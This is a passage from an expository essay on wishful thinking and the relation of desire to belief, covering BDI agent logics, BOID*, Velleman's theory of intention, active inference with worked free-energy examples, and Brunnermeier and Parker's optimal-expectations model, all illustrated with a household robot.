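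Supplying conditional beliefs takes more work than supplying times, because the designer has to describe what each action changes and what it leaves alone. A mistake in that description can let a useless plan pass the check. Thomason also observes that planning logics usually describe an action only for cases in which its preconditions hold. They do not specify what happens when a robot pushes a door that it wrongly believed was free to move.

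BDP cannot express a deadline, such as being home before the guests arrive, or a *standing desire*, which concerns all future times. "The door should be closed at all times" is a standing desire, and a robot that finds the door open has already failed to satisfy it. A designer would have to rewrite it as a desire for the door to be closed by the end of the next plan, and reintroduce it after every plan.

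Strong realism is a weaker requirement than BDP. Rao and Georgeff's branches can include events caused by other agents, so the robot may adopt the goal of a closed door merely because it believes its master could close it, even if the robot has no plan for achieving that goal.

### Must an agent want what it expects to follow?

Suppose the robot closes the window to keep out the rain and expects the air to become stale. If stale air then became one of its goals, the robot would have a reason to switch off the exhaust fan. The standard example in the literature is a patient who intends to have a tooth filled, believes it will hurt, and does not want the pain.

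Cohen and Levesque's realism does make the side effect a goal. The argument takes three steps:

1. The robot believes that closing the window makes the air stale, so this is true in every belief world.
2. Under realism every goal world is a belief world, so it is true in every goal world too.
3. The robot has the goal of closing the window, so the window closes in every goal world, and the air becomes stale in every one of them.

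Stale air is therefore a goal by definition. Fasli gives a more serious example, in which an agent intends to bomb a weapons factory and believes that the bomb will also kill children in a nearby school. If the same constraint applies to its intentions, the agent also intends to kill the children.

Strong and weak realism avoid the result by allowing goal worlds that are not belief worlds. Rao and Georgeff's patient can have a goal world in which the dentist fills the tooth painlessly. Pain is then not a goal, because it doesn't occur in every goal world. But the patient believes that this painless world is impossible, so such an agent must consult its beliefs, rather than its goal worlds, to find out what unwanted effects its plan will have.

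In a different defence, Cohen and Levesque argue that an agent intends a goal only if it keeps the goal until it believes that it has achieved it or never can. A patient who hears about a new anaesthetic and stops expecting pain drops pain as a goal at once, so the patient never intended it. Meyer and colleagues accordingly report that intending something does not in general imply intending its believed consequences. But the defence works only for patients who stop expecting the pain. A patient who expects it until it arrives seems to meet every condition in their version of the definition, and so to intend the pain.

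A rule that stops every believed consequence of a goal from becoming a goal would be too simple. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* that someone who has the goal of going to Madrid, and believes that Madrid is in Spain, may also have the goal of going to Spain. Means need to carry over as well. In Thomason's simpler logic, an agent that wants decaf concludes "I'll order decaf" through a belief default that leads from having decaf to ordering it. A default that leads from getting a dental filling to pain has the same form. A program that applies both defaults to its goals therefore acquires pain as an unwanted goal, but blocking both would stop it from ordering the coffee.

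### What BOID* changed

After the calculation, the original BOID cannot distinguish what the agent wanted from what it believes will follow. Broersen and colleagues write that a desire to go to the dentist may produce the belief that pain will follow, but not a desire for pain. Yet *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) describes each BOID component as passing on everything it receives along with its own conclusions. The resulting set contains both "dentist" and "pain", with no label to show which the agent wanted.

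*BOID\** (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) distinguishes rules by their direction. Forward rules start from what the agent believes or already intends, such as "if I visit the dentist, it will hurt". Backward rules start from a purpose, as in "in order to have my tooth filled, I visit the dentist". Rules for desires and obligations may only run backward, while rules for beliefs and intentions may run in either direction. The paper connects the two directions to Anscombe's contrast between fitting a record to the world and fitting the world to a list.

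The main example is an agent that wants dinner. To have dinner it needs to buy pasta, and to buy pasta it needs to go to the supermarket. From this chain, the agent forms an intention to go to the supermarket, and conditional intentions to buy pasta once there and to have dinner once it has the pasta. The agent would discard any chain that required something it firmly believes to be false.

With decaf, the chain runs from having the coffee back to its being available. The agent therefore forms the intention "if decaf is available, have it", and does not conclude that it is available. What happens next depends on its beliefs:

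- If it believes there is decaf, it goes ahead.
- If it believes there is none, it forms the intention not to have any.
- If it has no belief, the conditional intention stays inactive.

This improves on rejecting every plan until the agent knows more. However, *BOID\** has no step that makes the agent ask for the information it lacks. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* presents a similar idea in a logic where an agent's intentions rest on assumptions about the preconditions of its actions. The agent's beliefs and intentions are coherent as long as it can perform the actions with those preconditions satisfied.

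Pandžić and colleagues say that their method also solves the side-effect problem, but they do not work through an example. In the dentist's case, the backward chain contains the filling and the visit but not the pain, because the rule about pain runs forward. The agent therefore forms no intention to suffer. In the next round, however, the program combines intentions and beliefs to calculate the "goal generation extension". The intention adds the visit to this set, and the belief about visits then adds the pain. A planner that treated everything in the set as a goal would still aim at pain. The separation works only if the planner also tracks which rule produced each entry.

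Governatori and colleagues made another change seven years earlier. In their logic, beliefs restrict what an agent intends, but need not remove its desires or goals. For example, Alice would most like to spend Saturday visiting John. Failing that, she would visit her parents, and failing that, watch a film. When she learns that John is away, she intends to visit her parents, but visiting John remains her desire and her goal. An agent that had deleted the desire would have to acquire it again when John came home. The calculation is also efficient, since its running time grows only in proportion to the number and length of the rules.

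### When the evidence leaves a tie

In all these systems, desires don't influence what the agent believes. In *The role of goals in belief selection*, Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2009) argue for one exception, when an agent has to choose between sets of beliefs that the evidence supports equally.

Their example is a politician who wants to be re-elected. He believes that a liberal economic policy lowers unemployment, that government spending also lowers it, and that lower unemployment wins elections. Somebody he trusts then convinces him that a liberal policy will not get him re-elected. He must give up either his faith in the policy or his belief about what wins elections. He would like to go on believing in the policy, but that would be wishful thinking. Boella and colleagues compare what would happen instead:

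| | Lower unemployment wins elections, but liberal policy doesn't lower it | Liberal policy lowers unemployment, but that doesn't win elections |
|---|---|---|
| He keeps his belief about elections and increases spending | Re-elected | Not re-elected |
| He keeps his belief in the policy and does nothing | Not re-elected | Not re-elected |

They recommend keeping the belief about elections because doing so is never worse and sometimes better. He chooses the belief that leaves him something useful to do, which may not be the one he would prefer to be true. The argument assumes that his choice does not affect which column he is in, so it does not apply to beliefs that help make themselves true. It also treats wasted spending as harmless.

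A household robot with equally good evidence that the door is open and that it is closed could use the same reasoning. If it believes the door is open, it will go there and find out, but if it believes the door is closed, it will stay away. The robot can get the same benefit, however, by recording the door's state as unknown and going to look, without believing anything its evidence does not support. Boella and colleagues' exception is therefore most useful to an agent that cannot check and has too little time to plan for both possibilities.

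## Theories that treat desires and intentions as expectations

A rule that puts beliefs before desires works badly for an agent's beliefs about its own future actions. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, a robot that expects never to close the door cannot have the goal of closing it, even though deciding to close it would change that expectation.

Some philosophers conclude that deciding to do something and expecting to do it are the same state. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, goes further and treats desires in general as expectations. On both theories, an agent may sometimes be right to expect an outcome because it wants that outcome.

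### Intention as a belief that makes itself true

In "Intention and Uncertainty" (1971), the philosopher Paul Grice observed that it sounds odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not do it". This would make sense if intending involved believing that one will succeed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people also phrase their intentions as predictions, such as "I am going to close the door".

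J. David Velleman built a whole theory on this connection in *Practical Reflection* (1989). Bratman (1999), in *Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, describes where the theory starts, and the encyclopedia describes where it leads. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who act intentionally usually know what they are doing, and at least roughly why.
2. They know it without observing themselves and drawing conclusions, as an onlooker would have to.
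3. Knowing something involves believing it. So they have a belief about their action that does not rest on sufficient prior evidence.
4. People want to know what they are doing. If they expect to do something and then do it, their expectation comes true and this want is satisfied.
5. The expectation therefore tends to cause the action, and they are aware that it does.
6. An intention is a state that settles what a person will do and moves the person to do it. The expectation already does both, so it is the intention.

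Velleman concludes that intentions are "self-fulfilling expectations" that arise from a desire for their own fulfilment and represent themselves as doing so. In *Velleman on Intention*, Holton (2009) explains why the desire matters, using the example of an insomniac who believes he will not fall asleep and realises that this belief is keeping him awake. His expectation is self-fulfilling, but nobody would say he intends to stay awake.

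The last step is the most doubtful, because the first three show at most that a belief accompanies an intention. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, holds that a person who intends to do something must believe that it will happen, but that the intention is not even partly that belief.

The household robot could have intentions of Velleman's kind. Suppose it wants the door closed and therefore adds "I will close the door at 12:05" to its database of beliefs about the future. If it also has a rule to do whatever that database predicts it will do, it will close the door and make the belief true. Without the rule, the prediction would be unfounded. If the robot instead added `door(close)` to its beliefs about the present, the door would stay open. So the robot's desire can safely determine a belief only if the belief is about the robot's own action and something leads the robot to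 act on it.

### Predictions that nobody intends

The rule has an obvious fault. If a worn wheel leads the robot to predict that it will knock over a lamp on the way to the recharger, the rule requires it to knock over the lamp.

Bratman raised this objection against Velleman, calling it the problem of promiscuity. If people generally tend to fulfil their expectations about themselves, then expecting to trip over a step or mispronounce a word should move them to do so as strongly as an intention would.

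Velleman's definition excludes these expectations from intentions, since they do not come from a desire to trip or mispronounce a word. But the tendency in step 4 applies to any expectation, whatever its origin. A defender could reply that the wish to avoid a fall is usually stronger, but the person would still have some inclination to trip, which is hard to believe. In the robot's case, a designer would mark the predictions that the robot should carry out. The mark would then serve as a commitment, and the prediction alone would no longer be enough.

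Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, also identify intentions with beliefs, but without appealing to a general desire for self-knowledge. They argue that an intention is a belief based on practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what is worth doing. In an example they borrow from Anscombe, "I am going to fail this exam" can express either a prediction or an intention, depending on the student's grounds for believing it. It is a prediction if she believes it because she has not studied, and an intention if she believes it because failing seems worthwhile, perhaps to impress somebody.

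This also answers another of Bratman's objections, that the theory cannot separate what people intend from the side effects they foresee. Petra intends to fly to Paris and believes that the flight will contribute to global warming. Her belief that she will fly is based on thinking the trip worthwhile, while her belief about global warming is based on evidence about aeroplanes. Contributing to global warming is not one of her means to an end, so she does not intend it. *BOID\** similarly separates the dentist's visit from the pain by the direction of the rule that produced each.

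In Bratman's best-known counterexample, he intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home, but knows that once he is on his bicycle he may go into "auto-pilot" and ride past. He seems to intend to stop without believing that he will.

Marušić and Schwenkler reply that both the intention and the belief are partial. Following the philosopher Luca Ferrero, they write the full content of an intention to do φ like this:

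```
x intends to [PRE P1, P2, …] (φ IF C1, C2, …)
```

The *P*s are preconditions, without which the person cannot do φ, and the *C*s are conditions without which the person would choose not to do it. For the robot, "the door has not jammed" would be a precondition of closing the door, and "nobody is carrying a parcel through it" would be one of the *C*s. Bratman believes that he will stop at the bookshop provided his attention does not lapse, and on this account he intends no more than that.

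The reply protects the theory, but the resulting belief is not enough for planning. Marušić and Schwenkler also apply the reply to a basketball player, who intends to score provided that he does not shoot wrongly. A player who scores half the time and one who almost never misses could both be certain that they will score on that condition, yet they should plan differently for a miss. Each therefore also needs an ordinary estimate of his chance of success, which practical reasoning does not supply.

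### A leap in the Alps

Grice himself did not accept beliefs of this kind. He objected that if a decision were a belief formed without sufficient evidence, it would be "licensed wishful thinking".

Langton (2004) develops the worry in *Intention as Faith* with a story from the psychologist and philosopher William James. A climber in the Alps can escape only by a terrible leap, and he has never tried anything like it. Confidence would steady him enough to make the jump, but if he doubts, he hesitates until he is exhausted and then falls. James concluded that faith sometimes "creates its own verification". The idea is much older, and the Gifford Lectures' *Self-Verifying Beliefs* finds it in Vergil's account of a boat race, where one crew can do it because they think they can.

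Suppose, using invented figures, that the climber succeeds 90% of the time if he is confident and 30% of the time if he is not. If he believes he will make it, he has a 90% chance of being right, and if he believes he won't, he has a 70% chance of being right. Because each belief is well supported once he holds it, his wish to survive, rather than the evidence, determines which one he adopts.

Holton divides Langton's worry into two parts. The first is whether anyone can form a belief in this way. Suppose a box contains a card that has whatever colour you believe it has. You know that either "red" or "blue" would be correct if you believed it, but this is little help in coming to believe either. The second is whether you would be right to form the belief even if you could, since beliefs are supposed to fit the world.

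According to the encyclopedia, Velleman and the philosopher Gilbert Harman reply that people may form a belief without prior evidence if they know that it will be true and that they will have enough evidence for it once they have formed it. This covers a robot that has closed the same door a hundred times, but not James's climber, who has no evidence that confidence will get him across. Critics add that even a climber who knew that his belief would ensure success would be performing an act of faith, which seems a poor model for deciding to close a door. Kieran Setiya therefore proposes that people may form beliefs about their future actions without prior evidence when they know how to perform those actions.

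Marušić and Schwenkler deny that their theory permits leaps of faith. They hold that practical reasoning supports a belief by showing that the action is worthwhile, never by showing that the belief would be worth having. If somebody offered you money to believe that the card is red, you would have a reason to want that belief, but the money would not make any action of yours worthwhile. Similarly, the climber has a good reason to jump, but his need for confidence does not give him the kind of reason they accept for believing that he will land safely.

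Langton has a further objection to Velleman's step 4. A shopper who intends to buy butter puts some in her basket. On Velleman's account, she does this, in some sense, because she wants to know what she is doing, but if asked whether that was her aim, she would probably say no. Velleman compares the aim to that of avoiding pain while moving about, which guides people without their thinking of it. But most people would readily admit to avoiding pain if asked, whereas the shopper would reject Velleman's explanation. Langton concludes that, on this theory, everybody who intends anything is mistaken about why they act. The shopper's denial does not refute a claim about an unconscious mechanism, but it means that the evidence for the mechanism has to come from somewhere else.

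Grice proposed that people infer what they will do from the state of their will and what they know of their abilities. A robot could easily do the same. It would look up its commitment to close the door, find that this plan works 95% of the time, and predict with 95% confidence that the door will be closed. Marušić and Schwenkler consider this inference unnecessary, because someone deciding whether he will go to a wedding simply asks whether to go. But the inference takes a robot almost no computation, and it produces a probability estimate that can fall when the robot's arm wears out. It also lets the robot store its commitments and forecasts separately.

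### Reducing surprise by perceiving

According to active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, the brain has a model that predicts what the senses will register. When prediction and sensation disagree, the brain can revise the prediction or change the world so that the prediction comes true. *Modeling the subjective perspective of consciousness* (2020) proposes using the theory to reformulate belief-desire-intention agents, with preferences and desires encoded as expectations.

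The quantity that the agent reduces is *free energy*. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, divide it into two parts. In slightly simplified notation:

```
F  =  −E_Q[ln p(o|x)]  +  KL[Q(x) ‖ p(x)]
        inaccuracy            complexity
```

The terms are:

- *o* is the observation, such as a reading of "cold".
- *x* is the hidden state behind it, such as the actual temperature, which the agent cannot observe directly.
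- *p*(*x*) is the prior, the probability of each state before the observation.
- *p*(*o*|*x*) is the probability of the observation if the state is *x*.
- *Q*(*x*) is the agent's belief after the observation, as a probability for each state.
- *E*_Q is an average over the states, weighted by *Q*.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*p*). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

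Inaccuracy is high when the agent's belief makes the observation improbable, and complexity is high when the belief has moved a long way from the prior. Suppose the robot thinks that warm and cold are equally likely, and a sensor that is right 80% of the time reads "cold". Here are three beliefs it could form:

| Belief that the room is warm | Inaccuracy | Complexity | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
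| 50% (ignores the reading) | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 0% (trusts the reading completely) | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

The best of these is 20%, the same answer Bayes's rule gives. At 20%, free energy equals the *surprise* of the reading, −ln *p*(*o*), and no belief can make it lower. The theory uses free energy because computing the surprise directly may be impossible in a model with many states.

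The robot can reduce its free energy further only by getting a different reading. If its model gives a warm room a fixed probability of 0.9, a "cold" reading has a surprise of 1.35 and a "warm" reading 0.30. Closing the window makes a "warm" reading more likely. So perception reduces free energy by changing the belief, and action reduces it by changing what the agent senses.

### Choosing between two plans

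To plan, an agent has to score observations that it has not made yet. It does this with *expected free energy*, which Millidge and colleagues write for each plan, or policy, π:

```
G(π)  =  −E[ln p̃(o)]  −  E[KL[Q(x|o) ‖ Q(x|π)]]
           preferences       information gain
```

The new terms are:

- *p̃*(*o*) is the preference distribution, which gives a high probability to observations that the agent wants.
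- *Q*(*x*|π) is what the agent expects the state to be if it follows the plan.
- *Q*(*x*|*o*) is what it would believe after also making the observation *o*.
- *E* is an average over what the agent predicts that it will observe under the plan.

Suppose the robot prefers warm at 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for cold. It predicts that closing the window will give a warm room with probability 0.8, and that doing nothing will give one with probability 0.2. Its expected log preferences are:

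- Closing the window: 0.8 × ln 0.9 + 0.2 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.54
- Doing nothing: 0.2 × ln 0.9 + 0.8 × ln 0.1 ≈ −1.86

If the robot will be able to read the temperature exactly, it can also work out how much it expects to learn. Lower expected free energy is better:

| Plan | Expected log preference | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the window | −0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Do nothing | −1.86 | 0.50 | 1.36 |

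The robot closes the window. Information gain doesn't affect this choice, because an 80:20 forecast leaves as much to learn as a 20:80 one. In the full theory, the agent gives each plan a probability proportional to *e*^(−*G*), which comes to 79% for closing the window and 21% for doing nothing. A designer can have the agent pick a plan at random with these probabilities or always take the better plan.

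A preference of 0.9 for warmth differs from an ordinary desire for it because it can lead the robot to choose a less reliable method. Suppose the robot also had a heater that was certain to work. The heater's expected log preference is ln 0.9, or about −0.11, and its information gain is zero because the result is already known. Its expected free energy is therefore 0.11, which is worse than the window's 0.04, so the robot would choose the window even though it fails one time in five. In this example the formula favors predictions that resemble the preference distribution, and by its measure 80% is closer to 90% than 100% is. A designer can avoid this by raising the preference to 0.99, which gives scores of 0.01 for the heater and 0.43 for the window.

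### A reason to look

Information gain gives the agent observation goals. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the door is open, and that looking at the door and looking at a blank wall would satisfy its preferences equally well. A clear look at the door would make it certain, a gain of ln 2, or 0.69. It would learn nothing from looking at the wall, so it looks at the door. If it were already 99% sure that the door was closed, the gain would be only 0.06. If it started at 50% but its sensor were right only 80% of the time, the gain would be 0.19.

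In the version that Millidge and colleagues describe, a policy is a fixed sequence of actions, so it cannot contain "look, and close the door if it is open". The preference term therefore assigns no value to looking as a way to improve a later decision, and the robot needs something like information gain to make up for this.

But active inference rewards learning of every kind. Suppose the robot's model includes the number of books on a shelf, and it considers every number from 1 to 100 equally likely. Counting them would bring an information gain of ln 100, or about 4.6, more than six times as much as checking the door. Bulos's robot would never count the books, because its observation goals come from its desires. To avoid counting them, an active inference agent needs either preferences strong enough to outweigh the information gain or a model that leaves out the number of books.

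Advocates regard the information gain term as an advantage of the theory, since other designers often add an exploration bonus by hand. Millidge and colleagues dispute this. They define a "free energy of the future" by extending the ordinary formula to the future as directly as possible, and show that expected free energy equals this quantity minus information gain. The information gain term is therefore present "by construction" and does not follow from minimising free energy.

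They also argue that an agent using the direct extension would avoid learning. That conclusion depends on how one writes the agent's model of its preferences. If one uses the same model for both quantities, the information terms in the direct extension cancel, leaving only the preference term, and the agent would be indifferent to learning rather than opposed to it. Their main point still holds, because an indifferent agent has no reason to look at the door either.

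### When a preference is used as a prior

In the choice between plans, 0.9 measured how much the robot wanted warmth. Suppose that a programmer also uses it as the prior for perception, and the 80% reliable sensor reads "cold". By Bayes's rule, the chance that the room is warm is then:

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%

With an even prior, the probability would be 20%. The robot now thinks the cold room is probably warm only because it wants the room to be warm.

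The robot's mistake is using its preference for warmth as a prior probability. If the room had been warm on nine of the last ten days, 0.9 would be a sensible prior and 69% the right answer. The error grows with the strength of the desire. With a preference of 0.99, the robot would be 96% sure of warmth after the same reading.

More readings may or may not correct the robot's belief. If the robot carries its revised belief forward and the sensor's errors are independent, a second "cold" reading lowers it from 69% to 36%, and a third lowers it to 12%. If the robot starts again from its preference each time, its belief will return to 69% after every "cold" reading.

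Planning can go wrong in a similar way. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) considers an agent that treats a desired future observation as if it had already happened and infers what must have led to it. The agent takes into account how desirable the outcome is but not whether it can bring that outcome about. Suppose the room will be warm only if the sun comes out, which has a 10% chance. A robot that reasons from "the room will be warm" concludes that the sun is certain to come out.

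The expected free energy calculation avoids this by using separate distributions for predictions and preferences. The robot uses its ordinary model, which gives 0.8, to predict the result of closing the window, and uses the preference of 0.9 only to score that result. Thomason's planner similarly sets desires aside when it checks whether a plan will work. *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference* (2022) describes the same division, in which new observations update the agent's beliefs while its goals enter as preferred observations.

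Millidge and colleagues would make the separation explicit. Their agent has one model of what is likely to happen, which it also uses for perception, and makes a temporary copy that it biases towards what it wants. It then chooses the policy with the smallest divergence between the two:

```
choose π to minimise  KL[Q(o, x | π) ‖ p̃(o, x)]
```

The biased copy stays fixed during planning, so the agent can bring the biased and unbiased models closer together only by choosing actions with better predicted results. In the window and heater examples, the new formula gives the same scores as expected free energy because the robot reads the temperature exactly. With a noisy sensor the scores can differ, because the new formula gives some extra credit for going where observations are hard to predict. For the present moment, the proposal assumes that the two models agree about how states produce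 observations, on the grounds that it is no use wanting the present to be different.

### The dark room

An old objection to the theory, the *dark-room problem*, is that agents that act to reduce surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in it would surprise them. Suppose the phone in the living room rings in half of all hours, at random. Each hour then brings the household robot a surprise of 0.69. In a cupboard with no phone, the robot could predict every reading with certainty and its surprise would be zero, so by this reasoning it should move into the cupboard.

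The usual reply is that surprise depends on what an agent expects. Animals expect to be fed, warm and in company, so starving in a dark room would greatly surprise them. *Conscious active inference I* therefore describes the model as minimising the surprise of "unexpected *and undesirable* outcomes".

An outcome can be undesirable without being unexpected, such as a frost that the robot correctly forecast. If the robot measures surprise by its forecasts, then after a week with a nearly flat battery it should come to expect one, and the cupboard becomes attractive again. The reply works only if the expectation of a full battery survives that evidence and keeps sending the robot to the recharger, as a desire would. It therefore gets the robot out of the cupboard only by measuring surprise against *p̃*, what the robot wants, instead of *p*, what it predicts.

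Information gain gives the robot a different reason to leave, since it can learn nothing more in the cupboard. But if Millidge and colleagues are right, that reason does not follow from the aim of reducing surprise.

### Does the theory still have desires?

Some of the theory's leading defenders accept that it does not treat desire as a separate kind of mental state. In a reply on the dark-room problem, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark write that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions" (quoted in Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020, *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*). On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry. Defenders call this picture of the mind, which contains predictions but no drives or goals, a "desert landscape".

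Yon and colleagues object that a single state cannot be both a belief and a desire. Their example is reaching for a mug. According to the theory, the brain predicts that the hand is already on the mug, and reflexes move the hand until the prediction is true. To keep sensory evidence from correcting the false prediction in the meantime, the brain gives more weight, or *precision*, to the prediction and less to the senses.

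Suppose the hand is 30 centimetres from the mug, and the brain gives a weight of 0.9 to the prediction of zero distance and 0.1 to the senses. It then estimates the distance as 3 centimetres. If something knocks the hand 10 centimetres farther away, the estimate changes by only 1 centimetre. Giving the senses more weight would improve the estimate, but the prediction would then be revised to match them and would no longer drive the movement. Yet people notice such disturbances and correct their reach on the way. *Active inference and speech motor control* takes up the same objection for speech, where speakers monitor their own movements and correct errors as they go.

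Yon and colleagues add two clinical examples that are easier to describe if wanting and expecting are different states. People with drug addictions may expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel compelled to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things they believe have no effect.

This is a strong objection to an account in which one prediction serves as both belief and desire at every level of the brain. It is much weaker against the window-closing robot, which predicts warmth at 0.8 and prefers it at 0.9. Yon and colleagues suggest that models with separate predictions about the world and about possible actions could restore the distinction between beliefs and desires, though they thought theorists had not taken that step. Millidge and colleagues, writing in the same month, already described active inference as encoding an agent's goals in a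 desired distribution over observations.

Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer argue in *Active Inference Models Do Not Contradict Folk Psychology* (2022) that the two are compatible. *Active Inference* (2026), which proposes the theory as a way to describe agency in AI systems, likewise holds that it "explicitly preserves" the belief–desire structure. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (2024), Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld instead try to explain how a prediction could motivate action. They start with the idea that the brain gives priority to certain predictions, which they call "first priors". This priority then seems to provide the motivation, and a critic could fairly ask how it differs from wanting.

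Much of the disagreement comes from assuming that beliefs and desires represented in the same format must play the same role. Bulos's robot stores both as property–value pairs, so `door(close)` can appear in either database, yet nobody concludes that the robot has no desires. Active inference represents both as probabilities. The role of a distribution depends on whether new evidence revises it and whether the agent uses it to predict results or to score them. A model with separate distributions for predicting and scoring has something that works like a desire, whatever its designers call it. Yon and colleagues would welcome this, but they point out that it only partly fulfils the original ambition of explaining all behaviour by the reduction of prediction error.

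The separation also matters when explaining what an agent does. *Active Inference* argues that when such an agent behaves strangely, the fault lies in its beliefs, its preferences or its model, since it always optimises expected free energy. An observer may not be able to tell which. Leaving information gain aside, a robot that prefers warmth at 0.9 and thinks closing the window raises the chance of warmth by 60 percentage points will close it about as often as one that prefers warmth at 0.99 and thinks closing it adds 29 points. An observer could tell them apart without reading their models by giving both a heater that they know raises the chance of warmth from 20% to 80%. If they draw their actions from the probabilities described earlier, the first robot would turn the heater on 79% of the time and the second 94%.

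## When the belief changes and the world does not

The household robot would gain nothing by recording an open door as closed, but people can gain from believing what they hope is true. Someone waiting a week for a medical test result has a better week if she believes the result will be good, even if it turns out to be bad.

### The price of a hopeful belief

Two economists, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, built this pleasure into a model of choice. In their model, people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, so optimism makes them happier now. But they also act on their optimistic beliefs, which leads to worse decisions. The best belief is the one that balances the two. In the simplest version there are two periods, and all the consequences come in the second. Leaving out a discount factor that multiplies both terms, the formula is:

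```
W  =  ½ Ê[u]  +  ½ E[u]
```

- *u* is the utility of the outcome.
- *Ê*[*u*] is the utility that the person expects, given what she believes. This is what she looks forward to in the first period.
- *E*[*u*] is the average utility given the true probabilities. This is what she gets, on average, in the second period.
- *W* is her well-being, the average of the two.

She chooses her actions to maximise *Ê*[*u*], since her own beliefs are all she has to go on.

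Suppose there is a 40% chance of a storm hitting Anna's house tomorrow. She would lose 100 points in a storm, or 40 if she had put up shutters. Putting them up loses her another 6 points whether or not the storm comes. The shutters reduce her loss in a storm by 60 points, so she puts them up if she thinks the chance of one is at least 10%.

| Anna's belief about the chance of a storm | Shutters? | What she expects | What she gets on average | Well-being |
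|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (the truth) | Yes | −22 | −22 | −22 |
| 10% | Yes | −10 | −22 | −16 |
| 0% | No | 0 | −40 | −20 |

The best belief for Anna is that a storm has a 10% chance of coming, because that is the most hopeful belief that still leads her to put up the shutters. If she lost only 60 points in a storm without shutters, she would lose just 2 points on average by going without them. The best belief would then be that no storm is coming, which gives a well-being of −12.

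Anna either puts up the shutters or doesn't, but many decisions, such as how much to invest, are a matter of degree. Near the best choice, the loss from a mistake grows roughly with the square of the mistake, while the pleasure of optimism grows in proportion to the bias. Cutting the bias to a tenth therefore cuts the pleasure to a tenth, but the loss to about a hundredth. Because a small bias does so little harm relative to the pleasure it gives, perfectly accurate beliefs are almost never optimal in Brunnermeier and Parker's investment examples.

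A belief can please its holder even when it is pessimistic about the world. In one example, a risky asset has a 75% chance of doing well. At the equilibrium price, 78% of investors put the chance at 82% and buy the asset, while the other 22% put it at 38% and bet against it. Both groups are wrong about the probability, but each looks forward to winning its bet.

Economists usually defend the assumption that people hold accurate beliefs by arguing that such beliefs lead to the best outcomes. Brunnermeier and Parker reply that this is right only if looking forward to something has no value in itself. They treat the change in Anna's belief as unconscious rather than chosen, because if she knew that her mind had lowered the chance of a storm to 10% for her comfort, the figure would no longer comfort her. They also assume that people cannot work backward from their beliefs to the true probabilities.

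The model's weak point is that something in Anna's mind must respond to a probability she herself doesn't know. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people start out optimistic and think harder when a mistake would have serious consequences. If so, paying people to be accurate should reduce their wishful thinking.

### Shocks, losses and misread patterns

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested this prediction in a series of five experiments with 1,714 participants. A trial went like this:

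1. The participant saw a pattern on a screen and had to say which of two types it was.
2. One type carried a threat, which was a mild electric shock in the first experiment and a loss of money in the next three.
3. If the pattern was of the threatening type, the shock or loss followed with a probability of one in three, at some point in the eight seconds after the answer.
4. A correct answer could earn a bonus, but the answer had no effect on the shock or loss.

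The best strategy was therefore to identify the pattern as accurately as possible. But a participant who came to believe she had seen the harmless type would have less to worry about for eight seconds. She would also make more mistakes on threatening patterns and fewer on harmless ones. Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking by subtracting accuracy on threatening patterns from accuracy on harmless ones. For example, someone who correctly identifies 80% of harmless patterns and 70% of threatening ones scores 10 points. They also switched which type carried the threat, so the difference could not arise just because one type was easier to recognise.

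Participants were significantly less accurate on threatening patterns in every experiment with shocks or losses. The other results show what does and doesn't limit the bias:

| What changed | Effect on wishful thinking |
|---|---|
| The patterns were harder to make out | It increased |
| The bonus was higher, but effort hardly improved accuracy | No reduction |
| The bonus was higher, and participants could take longer to look | It fell among those who made more effort and became more accurate |
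| The possible loss was larger | No significant change, though participants reported more anxiety |
| The money at stake was a gain instead of a loss | It disappeared, and participants were pessimistic |

The largest bonuses were up to 200 times the smallest. In the first three experiments, participants who were offered more money took longer and reported concentrating harder, but they were no more accurate and no less wishful.

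This is a problem for the idea that the mind weighs the comfort of a belief against the harm of being wrong. Brunnermeier and Parker's model predicts that a higher bonus will reduce the bias and a larger loss will increase it, but neither effect appeared as predicted. The bonus reduced the bias only when participants could respond to it by getting better evidence. Clear evidence seems to limit wishful thinking more directly than a large penalty for being wrong.

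A participant might also report the harmless pattern for luck, without believing she saw it. Engelmann and colleagues say their data count against this explanation, and against the idea that fear just made people answer at random.

The results do not show that people generally believe what they want to be true. The strongest evidence against such a bias comes from experiments in which people stood to gain something, several of which Engelmann and colleagues review. Barron (2021) found that people responded evenly to good and bad news about their chances of winning a prize. Coutts (2019) found wishful thinking in one of three tasks. Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) found pessimism when they repeated an experiment that had previously shown wishful thinking.

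In a 2007 meta-analysis, Krizan and Windschitl found that people tend to predict the outcomes they want, but found no such effect on the probabilities they state. A football fan may pick her team to win and still give it a 40% chance, so a wishful prediction may not reflect a wishful belief. Other studies had reported that people discount bad news about their own future, but critics, including Shah and colleagues (2016), argued that ordinary Bayesian updating could produce the same results.

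The well-supported claim is therefore only that people tend to misread unclear evidence about a harm that may be coming. A household robot would most need to be accurate in these same situations.

### An agent that chooses what it sees

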